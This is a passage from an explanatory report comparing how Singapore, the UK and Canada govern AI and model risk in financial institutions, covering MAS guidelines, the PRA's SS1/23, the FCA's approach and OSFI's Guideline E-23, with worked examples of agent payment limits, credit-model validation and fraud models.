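Suppose a company's treasury agent can pay approved suppliers up to S$50,000 at a time. If it proposes a payment of S$120,000, the checkpoint blocks it. If the agent then proposes three payments of S$40,000, each is within the limit, so the checkpoint blocks them only if the firm has also set a limit on the total. A payment of S$30,000 to an approved supplier whose bank details changed that morning would be within both limits and might still be fraud. The framework can enforce only the rules a firm has written, so the firm has to anticipate cases like these.

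The white paper's case studies involve Ant Financial, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, and cover corporate banking, wealth management and insurance. Lim reports that firms have applied the framework to payments, treasury operations and dealings with clients. The framework should be easier to test in payments than in wealth management, because a checkpoint can detect a payment that exceeds its limit, while an agent that recommends an unsuitable investment may break no rule that a checkpoint could apply. The records should be valuable in both cases, because they show a reviewer the agent's proposal as well as the result.

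### What firms objected to, and what MAS changed

MAS took comments on its draft guidelines until the end of January 2026. It later said respondents had expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA, which has about 150 member firms, expressed that support and then set out 13 pages of objections and requests.

Its main objection on ratings was to the complexity factor. Most members thought a simple model that affects clients can be high-risk while a complex internal tool is low-risk, so they wanted complexity to be a secondary factor. They also objected that the draft classed all AI agents as complex, which would make the factor less useful for distinguishing one agent from another. The loan formula and the coding assistant partly support their view. However, complexity also affects how likely a firm is to notice that a system has gone wrong,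 and ratings of impact and reliance don't measure that.

The draft called for a dedicated committee if a firm's overall AI risk was material. ASIFMA replied that most firms already had committees that could do the job, and that international groups should be able to use global or regional ones. Its members wanted full inventory entries only for higher-risk uses, and asked whether several agents running on one system needed separate entries. They thought it unrealistic to expect firms to reproduce an AI system's results, doubted that every system could have a "kill switch", and objected that the draft was so detailed that it mentioned types of processor.

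Some of the requests were in tension, which leaves MAS little chance of satisfying everyone. ASIFMA asked MAS what "materially dependent" on AI meant, but cautioned against definitions or thresholds that would limit firms' own judgement. It criticised the draft as too prescriptive in places and asked for examples, criteria or sample metrics in others. A firm can reasonably want both, since a detailed example helps if it is optional but gets in the way if an examiner treats it as a rule.

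MAS compromised on timing. The draft had a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters. ASIFMA suggested a longer or phased one, with more time for areas such as inventories, life-cycle controls and third-party governance. The final version gives firms 12 months for oversight and risk management systems and 24 months for life-cycle controls and capabilities. The draft grouped the inventory with risk management systems, so firms will probably still have to complete it in the first year. That order makes sense because a bank has to identify its AI systems before it can apply controls to them.

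MAS held its position on third-party AI. Most of ASIFMA's members wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys directly, not AI that suppliers use to provide some other service. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate. Third-party AI was one of many life-cycle controls in the draft, but Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists it among the four key expectations.

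MAS postponed the question of agents. ASIFMA had argued that the draft still relied on the assumptions of traditional machine learning, and had asked for guidance on how risks build up along a chain of agents. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Until then, SAFR, which firms helped write, is the most specific text they have.

### Whether the handbook becomes a standard

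The MindForge handbook is voluntary. It would become a de facto standard if firms that departed from it had to explain why, and there are already signs of this. Linklaters advises financial institutions to assess themselves against the 17 considerations and adopt the practices in proportion to their risks. Hogan Lovells thinks the handbook and the guidelines together make it more likely that MAS will look at AI governance in routine inspections. An examiner who does so will want a benchmark, and the handbook follows the same four headings as the guidelines.

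Some suppliers have gone further. The data company Alation offers a guide called *Three Steps To MindForge Compliance*, which promises to help firms meet the "requirements" in the operational handbook and warns that time is running out. But the handbook only makes recommendations, so a firm can't be out of compliance with it. The guide is marketing and therefore weak evidence of what MAS will do. Still, a compliance officer who hears from enough suppliers that compliance is required may find it safer to follow the handbook than to argue.

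Firms have also asked for such documents. ASIFMA's members said they could accept the 12-month transition if MAS provided checklists, toolkits and templates for self-assessment. They were divided about an inventory template because some worried that optional guidance could become a "prescriptive tool".

The result may be looser, however. No examiner has yet applied the guidelines, since the first sections take effect in October 2027. International banks already have global frameworks, and ASIFMA pressed MAS to accept them. The 17 considerations have no pass marks, so two firms could follow them all and still test their models to very different depths. The handbook will probably standardise what firms put on file, such as inventories, ratings and sign-offs, more than how well their systems have to perform. Small insurers without an AI team are likely to follow it most closely, while it may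 change very little at DBS, which helped write it.

Rajah & Tann reports that the handbooks will be updated in line with MAS's guidelines. MAS has also planned a working group of MindForge members and other experts to write further resources. The group is part of BuildFin.ai, the programme that also produced SAFR. MAS's Future of Finance Institute started operations in November 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that the institute will bring firms together to share practical ideas, develop good practices for agents and strengthen AI risk management.

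The institute's interim chief executive is Alan Lim, who heads the MAS office for financial infrastructure and AI. ASIFMA had addressed its objections to the draft guidelines to Lim in his MAS role. Having one person in both roles should help to keep the handbook and the guidelines consistent. It also makes the regulator's view harder to distinguish from the industry's, and a firm might understandably treat the institute's good practices as MAS's expectations.

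### What is left of FEAT

According to Baker McKenzie, MAS meant the guidelines to complement FEAT, not replace it. The handbook also expressly builds on the FEAT principles, so all 14 still stand. But the emphasis has changed, because fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency were all among the seven dimensions in the 2023 list of generative AI risks, and only accountability is prominent in the headings of the 17 considerations.

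None of those headings mentions fairness or transparency. Two refer to ethics, covering whether a system's design and its use of data are compatible with "ethical, regulatory, and organisational standards". This is close to FEAT principle 5, under which a firm follows its own ethical code. Principle 6 was more demanding because it held AI to at least the same standards as human decisions, and no heading corresponds to it.

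More of the principles survive in the guidelines. The draft expected firms to define fair outcomes and have matching controls. According to Sanganeria, of the compliance company Lexplosion, it also expected them to test generative AI for bias. The draft covered explanations too, and ASIFMA's questions about what firms must disclose to customers and how to offer them redress suggest that the customer-facing principles carried over in some form.

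However, each firm still defines fairness for itself, as it did under Veritas. In one short paragraph on the subject, ASIFMA asked MAS to define "protected attributes" in the Singapore context, explain how to handle other data that can stand in for them, and give more concrete direction on fairness tests. FEAT had left the definition of protected attributes open in 2018, and large firms were still asking for one seven years later, even after two consortia and a software toolkit had followed.

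Now that fairness is part of a text about risk management, how closely anyone examines it depends on the system's rating. Under FEAT, a firm starts with a decision about a person and considers whether it can justify that decision. Under the guidelines, it rates the system first, so a marketing model that occasionally makes worse offers to foreign nationals may get a low rating and a light check. However, a bank that skipped a Veritas assessment faced few consequences, whereas examiners can ask to see a fairness control under the guidelines. That may do more for customers than a better-worded principle that nobody enforces.

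Ethical questions that don't fit a risk rating now depend more on individual firms. DBS has had a test called PURE for its use of data since 2018. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the test requires each use to be purposeful, unsurprising to the customer, respectful of social norms and explainable. The "unsurprising" condition deals with data such as shopping habits, whose use the FEAT fairness principles left open. A bank could test this condition by describing the use to a few hundred customers and asking whether they had expected it.

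## The United Kingdom: model risk principles and public-private forums

Britain has no equivalent of the Veritas questionnaire or the MindForge handbook. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of large banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers. The Bank and the FCA have twice brought firms together to discuss AI. But the PRA itself wrote the most detailed text that a British bank can check its AI against, and that text covers models of every kind.

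### Which banks SS1/23 covers

The Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles in May 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, and they took effect a year later. They apply to British banks, building societies and some investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against losses. They do not cover insurers, credit unions or the British branches of foreign banks. They also do not cover a digital lender that uses machine learning for every loan decision but calculates its capital with the regulator's standard formulas.

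The PRA narrowed the scope after consulting. Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* notes that the final text was also less prescriptive than the draft, and that the PRA put off deciding how the principles would apply to other banks until it had settled simpler rules for small ones. Only 11 of the 26 respondents answered the consultation's question about AI and machine learning.

Within a covered bank, the principles apply to far more than capital models. A guest article for the trade body UK Finance warned banks not to overlook this wider scope, which technical staff at the Bank of England had confirmed when asked. A model that scores personal loans is therefore in scope, even if the bank never uses it to calculate capital.

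Insurers still had no equivalent in early 2026, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing. The PRA was pressing them on AI through a supervision letter instead.

### The five principles

| Principle | What the bank does | Where AI makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and classification | Adopts the PRA's definition of a model, keeps a firm-wide inventory, and sorts models into tiers by materiality and complexity | Complexity can include unstructured data such as social-media feeds, poor explainability and potential bias |
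| 2. Governance | The board sets limits on model risk and approves the policy, a senior manager answers for the framework, and internal audit checks it | Policies have to keep up with new technologies |
| 3. Development and use | Developers state the model's purpose, justify the data, test the model and document it | Data should contain no "inappropriate bias", and tests should cover models that change themselves |
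| 4. Independent validation | People outside the development team review the model before use and again at intervals | Nothing specific, but a higher tier brings closer review |
| 5. Risk mitigants | The bank has procedures for adjusting a model that underperforms, and for reviewing those adjustments | Nothing specific |

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) has no separate principle for AI. On its summary page, AI appears in a sub-principle that covers it only as far as it affects the use of models in general. Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told the Chancellor in a 2026 letter that the principles were technology-neutral but deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

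The PRA sets no minimum level of explainability for models. If a bank can't describe how a model works in non-technical terms, the model gets a higher complexity rating, which can put it in a higher tier with more rigorous validation. Under SS1/23, a bank can therefore use a model that it would struggle to explain to a customer, provided it validates the model rigorously enough.

The tiers also reflect the PRA's concern with banks' soundness. Materiality depends on the money at stake, the number of customers, the model's importance to decisions, and its possible effect on the bank's solvency and financial performance. A model whose mistakes mostly hurt customers could therefore rate fairly low.

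### Validating a machine-learning credit model

Suppose a bank scores personal loans with a simple formula that adds up weighted facts about the applicant. It wants to replace this formula with a machine-learning model made of several hundred small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. The bank needs evidence for each of the five parts of Principle 4.

The bank first has to show that its validators are independent. Banks with their own capital models need separate reporting lines for validators across all their models, and validators should have access to the board or its committees. An organisation chart can show the reporting lines, and minutes of a meeting where a validator raised an objection would be good evidence of access.

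The independent review covers the model's theory, inputs, calculations and outputs. Developers must document their work in enough detail for an outside expert to replicate the results. For the new model, that means keeping the exact training data, code, settings and any random numbers used in training. If the validators follow the documents and get noticeably different scores, the bank has a problem regardless of how good the model is.

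The validators then look for weaknesses in the developers' tests. Burning Cost quotes the PRA as warning banks in 2025 that machine-learning models are "particularly prone to overfitting due to high parameter counts". An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The table shows how this might look for the loan model. The made-up figures give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

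| Loans used in the test | Old formula | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to fit the model | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Others from the same years | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Those from the following year | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The new model looks better until the validators test it on later loans. The PRA asks for tests across different economic conditions and, where practicable, comparisons with alternative models, so a competent validator should find this. But the PRA doesn't set a maximum drop in performance, so the result depends on the bank's own rule. The new model passes if the rule requires a score of at least 0.70 on later loans, but fails if the rule allows a drop of at most 0.05 from the first row to the last.

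For process verification, the bank has to show that the live system does what the validators approved, for example by running 1,000 old applications through the approved and live versions and comparing the scores. This can catch errors such as a data feed that supplies monthly income where the model expects annual income.

Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it against the thresholds it has set. The PRA's list of tests includes comparing the model with alternative estimates and studying cases where staff overrode it. If underwriters reverse many of the model's refusals and nearly all of those borrowers repay, the model is probably too strict for some kind of applicant.

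Models that retrain themselves need more care. Suppose each weekly update lowers the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. No single update would breach a one-point limit, but after ten weeks the rate would have fallen by two points. The PRA expects banks to test any material change that builds up over time by comparing the old and new outputs with what borrowers actually did.

Finally, the bank revalidates the model periodically. The frequency depends on the tier, and the PRA gives no number of months.

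A bank could do all of this without calculating a fairness metric. Developers should make sure there is no inappropriate bias in the data, but the PRA leaves it to the bank to decide which bias is inappropriate and how to look for it. Validators can also miss problems that come from several models together. Three researchers at Santander's AI lab, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, describe lending models that reduce an applicant's score when the data are thin:

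cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the bank's chosen level of caution. Each model passes its own check if it treats any two applicants with the same cautious score alike. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, and each group's estimates follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The bank sets λ to 1 and approves applicants with cautious scores of 60 or more. If the uncertainty is 2 points for people with long credit histories and 8 points for recent immigrants, the bank approves about 79% of the first group and 58% of the second. If every model in the bank uses the same thin credit files, every model passes its check even though the same people are disadvantaged each time.

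The Santander researchers showed this in a simulation, so it isn't evidence about any real bank. The PRA expects banks to track how their models depend on one another, which would help someone notice the shared credit files. But a validator who reviews one model for one purpose has little reason to add up the effects on a group of customers.

### Banks' difficulties with the principles

In October 2025, well over a year after SS1/23 took effect, the PRA held two roundtables on AI for chief risk officers from 21 firms (PRA, 2025). The agenda in the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) allotted 20 minutes for officials to present their thinking and 80 minutes to discuss the firms' challenges and "what guidance is needed".

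*The PRA's AI roundtable*, the consultancy Jaywing's account of the event, reports that the regulator had found banks applying several core expectations inconsistently to AI models. They struggled to quantify how much AI model risk they would accept, and they placed some models in the wrong tier. The second mistake is potentially more serious, because a model in too low a tier gets lighter validation, so the bank is less likely to notice the mistake.

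These banks had long experience of model risk, so their trouble suggests that even experts must do a lot of work to apply a general text. Breeden and Woods wrote that the PRA intended to build on SS1/23 in 2026, using examples of good practice from its supervision.

An amendment that April dealt with stress tests, in which banks model how they would cope with a severe recession. Banks with their own capital models now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of an older statement. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes the change as removing a duplicate requirement, but Lagan, writing for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, calls it "a genuine tightening" that closed a gap.

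### Two forums without a toolkit

British regulators had been interested in AI for years before SS1/23. The law firm Latham & Watkins traces this interest to the FCA's 2016 paper on big data in insurance and its 2019 joint survey with the Bank. The Bank and the FCA then ran the AI Public-Private Forum from October 2020 to October 2021, with members from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities.

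The forum covered data, model risk and governance, and published its final report in February 2022. The report described the obstacles firms faced and gave examples of good practice, such as getting data scientists and risk staff to talk early in a model's development. This is sensible advice, but an assessor couldn't do much with it because it doesn't specify how early the two teams should talk or what they should have agreed by the end.

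The Bank, the PRA and the FCA followed the forum with a discussion paper in October 2022. The law firm TLT reports that respondents broadly saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. According to Breeden and Woods, respondents also said that further guidance or best practice could help. Firms were content with the rules but unsure how to apply them, much like the Canadian and Asian firms that had asked their own regulators for clarification.

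In May 2025 the Bank of England and the FCA set up a second group, the AI Consortium. The Bank presents it as one of the ways it keeps in touch with practitioners, alongside a survey of firms every two years. Unlike the Veritas teams, members of the British groups mainly contribute their experience, and the regulators decide what to do with it.

Neither group appears to have produced a shared test, checklist or code. As a result, nobody can mistake an industry document for the regulator's view, which is an advantage over the Singapore approach, but each of the 21 firms at the PRA's roundtables had to work out its own thresholds for overfitting.

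The government later added two individual advisers, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. Their job was to advise the Treasury on promising uses of AI and to engage with regulators.

### What advisers and trade bodies supplied

Consultancies and law firms filled some of the gap. PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks* (2023) lists the changes between the draft and final versions of SS1/23, and Jaywing and Grant Thornton explain where banks are likely to fall short. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard published a table of five bodies that had produced material on AI in finance within 18 months, with the legal force of each document, but firms that need this table to find out what applies to them are still a long way from testing a model.

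These guides are useful introductions, but the detailed work goes to paying clients. Two banks with different consultants can end up with different tests for the same principle, and their competitors will not see either set.

Trade bodies might have organised a common approach, but their members disagreed about whether they wanted one. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, told the FCA that members wanted "targeted clarity" on how existing frameworks apply to specific uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some saw value in non-binding examples. Others wanted any clarification to be based on clearly defined problems supported by evidence. Their caution resembles that of the Asian firms that feared an optional template would become a rule.

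### Existing rules and live testing

The FCA decided against rules specific to AI. *AI regulation in financial services*, by the law firm BCLP, summarises the case the FCA made to Parliament's Treasury Committee. The FCA relies mainly on three existing frameworks. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, the senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for parts of the business, and the operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running through disruption.

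The FCA also helps firms with testing. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives them computing power, data and AI tools for experiments, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). AI Live Testing provides regulatory support and oversight for firms ready to use a system in real markets.

The FCA took applications for the first cohort of live testing from July to September 2025 and planned to start work with the chosen firms in October. Applications for the second cohort were due to open in January 2026. The FCA planned to take roughly five to ten firms in each cohort, and said it might take more if they proposed a good range of uses. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports that many of the systems were for retail customers, including tools to resolve debts, give financial advice, handle complaints and guide spending. The FCA's technical partner was Advai, which tests AI systems.

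Supervised testing can reveal problems that a questionnaire won't, because real customers misunderstand things and ask questions nobody planned for. But the trials are small, so they can miss rare harms. If a debt adviser gives seriously harmful advice to one customer in 2,000, a trial with 1,000 customers has about a 61% chance of containing no such case. The firms also volunteered and were confident enough to let the regulator watch, so their results are weak evidence about the firms that stayed away.

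The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of a roughly 12-month process, but doesn't appear to have published one yet. The main public product so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that draws on live testing, the sandbox and ordinary supervision.

### The dispute over guidance

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of waiting to see what happened while consumers were exposed to harm. It recommended that the FCA publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a republished Latham & Watkins article. The article reports that firms liked the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but found it hard to tell how existing rules applied in new situations.

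The FCA promised more guidance in response. Also in January, it began the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. The result, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) covered in the summer, largely backed the FCA's approach. The law firm HSF Kramer quotes the review as calling the principles-based framework a "credible foundation" for a financial system that uses AI. The review's seven recommendations left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, though the firm expected the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI.

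The review identified a weakness in supervising firms one at a time. If many firms depend on the same AI systems, a fault could affect all of them at once, even if each had managed its own risks properly, and a validator at one bank can't test for a failure across firms.

Both sides have a reasonable case. Bad advice does a customer the same harm whether it comes from a person or a chatbot, so it makes sense to apply the same duty to both. Detailed guidance on chatbots would also have gone out of date quickly once firms turned to agents. But the senior managers regime holds individuals accountable, and an executive who has to sign off an AI system needs to know roughly how much checking is enough. "Good outcomes" doesn't specify that, and neither did "fairness" in Singapore.

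The FCA published its collection of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, within the committee's deadline. Latham's article divides it into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The collection also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers, as O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*. Latham's lawyers turned the examples into action points and advised firms to compare each AI use with them and keep evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

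Others disagreed about how much the examples had clarified. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, welcomed them as a timely reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that they did little to explain what the regulator expects. Examples help with clear cases, but much less when a manager's system falls between the good example and the poor one.

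This could soon matter more. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expected it to act through supervision and enforcement. A firm facing such action might object that nobody had told it what counted as a failing, and the FCA could reply that the Consumer Duty was already binding.

In November, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank issued non-binding cyber security practices because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The same month, the FCA (2026) launched a platform with real examples of how financial firms use AI, to help others spot trends and opportunities.

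On 24 November the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They stress transparent communication with customers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026). The FCA addressed them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It can examine a bank against such expectations, but it has much less power over a technology company that provides no regulated service. Prompted by the Mills Review, the FCA plans to reconsider where the boundary of regulation should lie.

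## Canada: Guideline E-23 and the Financial Industry Forum on AI

OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, held workshops on AI with firms while it was rewriting its guideline on model risk, so we can trace an idea such as fairness from the workshops to the final text.

The first version of Guideline E-23, from 2017, covered only banks and other deposit-takers. In May 2022, OSFI's *Proposed Revisions to Guideline E-23 on Model Risk Management* announced plans to extend it to insurers and pension plans and to address risks that AI was making worse. OSFI wanted the revised guideline to take effect in June 2024. It published a draft in November 2023 and the final text in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, almost three years later than planned.

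### The first forum and EDGE

OSFI held the first Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence in 2022 with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body that works with the financial industry. OSFI's report on the forum, *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the participants in its four workshops. They came from Canada's five largest banks, insurers such as Manulife and Sun Life, pension funds, universities, and federal and provincial regulators. The list included no consumer organisation. Speakers came from Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Reserve, and an MAS official contributed through an interview.

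Participants at the first workshop chose four subjects for the remaining workshops: explainability, data, governance and ethics (EDGE). The report calls these principles, but they name subjects and explain why they matter, whereas each of Singapore's FEAT principles describes something a firm should do.

In the discussions, participants agreed that the right amount of explanation depends on what is being explained, who needs to understand it, how much is at stake and how complex the model is. They disagreed about black-box models, whose workings people can't readily follow. Some preferred models simple enough to understand directly, while others were comfortable using a second model to explain the first. The report warns that this second approach can fail. It cites researchers who built deliberately biased models and got two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to produce explanations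 that hid the bias, which means a bank could file a reassuring explanation of a model that discriminates.

On ethics, participants found no universal definition of fairness. One of their examples was travel history, which a bank might reasonably use to detect fraud but not to judge whether someone deserves a loan. They also discussed how fairness tests lack data because Canadian firms often don't use personal attributes and sometimes don't collect them. The report notes that Canada doesn't explicitly prohibit firms from collecting and using this data to assess bias.

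The forum came closest to proposing a shared tool when it discussed suppliers. Some participants thought suppliers would reject contract terms on explainability unless every financial institution insisted on them. Others suggested that an independent body could certify suppliers' models, though this could create a monopoly and a general certificate might mean little for a particular use. Participants agreed that voluntary industry-wide standards could work.

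They also saw a working assessment tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Canadian federal departments have to complete for automated decisions. It scores a system by its effect on the people concerned, and the score determines which safeguards the department needs. Departments complete the assessment themselves, with peer review for some systems. Nobody appears to have produced a version for banks.

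The report opens with a disclaimer that nobody should interpret it as guidance from OSFI or any other regulator, "currently or in the future". This probably suited the firms, because participants had asked for best-practice advice that would not become a regulatory expectation.

### The second forum and AGILE

The second forum looked at external threats to firms as well as the risks of their own models. Its four workshops in 2025 covered security in May, financial crime and then financial stability in October, and consumer protection in November. According to OSFI's final report, *FIFAI II*, more than 170 people took part, this time including consumer advocates. The sponsors were OSFI, the Global Risk Institute, the finance ministry, the central bank, the financial intelligence agency and the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC).

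The report came out in March 2026 and introduced another acronym, AGILE:

- **Awareness:** boards should understand AI risks, and banks should include AI-driven economic shocks in their stress tests.
- **Guardrails:** firms should have tested controls, human oversight of important decisions, and ways for consumers to seek redress.
- **Innovation:** firms should invest in AI and adopt it boldly.
- **Learning:** staff, managers and consumers should learn more about AI.
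- **Ecosystem resiliency:** firms and authorities should share information about threats and set common standards for critical suppliers.

A few of the recommendations are easy to test. For example, an assessor could check the recommendation to give each AI agent its own digital identity by looking for agents that share a login. Most recommendations are much vaguer, such as promoting "a culture of cyber vigilance", and none has a pass mark. The report also recommends shared inventories of approved suppliers and certification frameworks, so certification was still only a proposal three years after the first forum's report.

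Participants thought that Canadian firms had generally followed the EDGE principles. The report supports this with rankings from Evident Insights, a company that compares how banks and insurers use AI. Canada's five largest banks and two of its insurers were among the global top 15 for transparency about responsible AI. But a bank can be transparent about its principles without testing its models well.

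The Global Risk Institute then tried to make AGILE more concrete in *Strategic Actions for AI-Enabled Financial System Resilience*. Its proposals include designating critical AI suppliers as essential financial infrastructure and building a better digital identity system. These are mainly jobs for governments, so they don't help a bank check its own model.

### What the final guideline covers

OSFI applies the final Guideline E-23 to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks. That is much broader than Britain's SS1/23, which covers only some banks. OSFI dropped pension plans after the consultation. The guideline has three outcomes and 12 principles:

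| Outcome | Principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1. The firm understands and manages model risk throughout the enterprise | 1.1 Clear reporting lines and enough skilled staff; 1.2 a framework that fits the firm's strategy and appetite for risk; 1.3 models that suit their business purpose |
| 2. The firm manages models according to risk | 2.1 Identify and track all models in use or recently retired; 2.2 rate their risk; 2.3 match the effort to the rating |
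| 3. Governance covers a model's whole life | 3.1 Sound and flexible policies; 3.2 suitable data; 3.3 standards for development; 3.4 independent review; 3.5 controlled deployment; 3.6 standards for monitoring and retirement |

The loan model in the introduction to model risk management went through most of this sequence. The risk rating also determines which models can skip it. A firm can create a category for negligible risk and exempt the models in it from full life-cycle governance, provided it has a robust process for approving and tracking the exemptions. A tool that summarises internal meetings might qualify, but the exemption would no longer be safe if staff began using the tool to summarise customers' complaints. OSFI expects firms to update a rating when a model's use changes materially, so firms need a way to notice such changes.

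AI appears throughout the guideline. When a firm proposes an AI model, its owner should consider how transparent the model needs to be, whether a black-box model needs other controls, and whether the model could produce biased outcomes or harm privacy. Reviewers later check that the model's outputs are "appropriately explainable".

In 2022 OSFI planned to set out the levels of explainability it expected for different degrees of risk. The final guideline lists factors that affect how much explanation a model needs, such as its autonomy and its impact on customers, but firms set the requirement themselves. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, wrote that firms had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. That is a stronger requirement than the one in the guideline, which allows a firm to use a model it can only partly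 explain if it can justify doing so.

### What happened to ethics and fairness

The four EDGE subjects fared very differently in the guideline:

| EDGE subject | In the final guideline | Left to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Considerations at each stage from design to deployment | How much explanation each model needs |
| Data | A principle of its own, with a list of properties that good data should have | How closely data must match the target population |
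| Governance | Most of the 12 principles | Roles, thresholds and levels of approval |
| Ethics | Short mentions in passages on staff, purpose and data | What counts as unfair, and how to measure it |

It is hard to know how much of this came from the forum, because OSFI's 2022 letter covered data, accountability, explainability and bias almost a year before the forum's report. The forum may have influenced the guideline's position on who should work on models. The 2022 letter named legal and compliance staff, the forum's diagram of an AI governance team added ethics, and the final guideline calls for "legal or ethics professionals as appropriate".

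Fairness became less prominent with each version. In 2022 OSFI called it one of the main evolving topics in AI and considered making someone accountable for it. OSFI's *Draft Guideline E-23*, published in November 2023, listed fairness among the issues for data policies to cover. The word doesn't appear in the final guideline, where OSFI instead tells firms to consider how unwanted bias in data could lead to unfair outputs "with associated reputational risks".

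That phrase fits OSFI's definition of model risk, which is about harm to the institution, including its finances, operations and reputation. The effect on customers is one factor in a model's risk rating, but, as under SS1/23, a reviewer could follow every principle without calculating a fairness metric.

The guideline also contains no expectation that firms tell customers when they use AI or give customers a way to challenge a decision. Participants in the first forum had generally agreed that customers should know when they are dealing with AI, and had discussed customers' right to recourse.

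OSFI has a reasonable defence, because its main job is to keep institutions sound, while FCAC supervises how banks treat consumers. But this division helps customers only if FCAC covers what OSFI leaves out. The clearest attempt to do so comes from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), whose *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* addresses sound commercial practices and aims to protect consumers. According to Mondaq's *AMF publishes draft guideline on AI use by financial institutions*, the draft called for firms to validate AI systems for bias and discrimination.

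The Quebec guideline takes effect on the same day as E-23 (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, 2026, *Quebec’s AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*). It covers insurers, financial cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions that the AMF authorises. An applicant's protection could therefore depend partly on which regulator supervises the lender.

### Negotiating over the hard cases

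When OSFI published the final guideline, it also released a summary of the comments it had received and its responses. Some of the exchanges show firms asking what a principle meant and OSFI handing the question back:

| What firms asked for | How OSFI responded |
|---|---|
| Three years to prepare, not the 12 months proposed | A start date about 20 months after publication |
| How to approve changes to a model that is always changing | Some extra text, but firms set their own criteria for a material change |
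| A grace period to validate suppliers' updates after deployment | No, but a firm may make exceptions for limited and specific uses |
| What to do when a supplier won't share enough documentation | No change; the firm has to make sure it gets enough |
| How often to review hundreds of models | No set frequency; the risk rating should decide |
| How closely live data must match development data | No threshold; reviewers should assess this, and standards can vary with risk |

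OSFI made some concessions to firms. It dropped an explicit reference to risks further downstream, limited the inventory to models with more than negligible risk, and removed a circular depiction of the life cycle that didn't suit models that recalibrate themselves. It conceded much less on third-party models, making no specific change in response to six of the eight comments about them.

A good argument for leaving these decisions to firms is that a rule for when a fraud model has changed too much would be useless for a mortgage model refitted once a year. Exempting suppliers' models from validation would also encourage banks to buy the systems they understand least.

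The response on documentation is less convincing. Participants in the second forum acknowledged that even Canada's largest institutions may have limited leverage over big technology suppliers, and a small insurer has less. OSFI can hold the insurer responsible for getting the documents, but that doesn't give the supplier a reason to provide them. A shared list of requirements might give suppliers a reason, as participants in the first forum had suggested. MAS heard similar complaints about suppliers in Singapore and also kept firms responsible.

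### A fraud model that keeps learning

Suppose a bank has a model that scores card payments for fraud and blocks the most suspicious. The model is updated every night using newly confirmed frauds. This is valuable because fraudsters change their methods quickly, and a model updated only after a quarterly review would miss the new methods.

OSFI expects firms to approve model changes before implementing them. Its list of events that should prompt a review includes changes to parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine its scores. Taken literally, these expectations would require a review and an approval every night, so the bank needs a way to separate routine changes from material ones.

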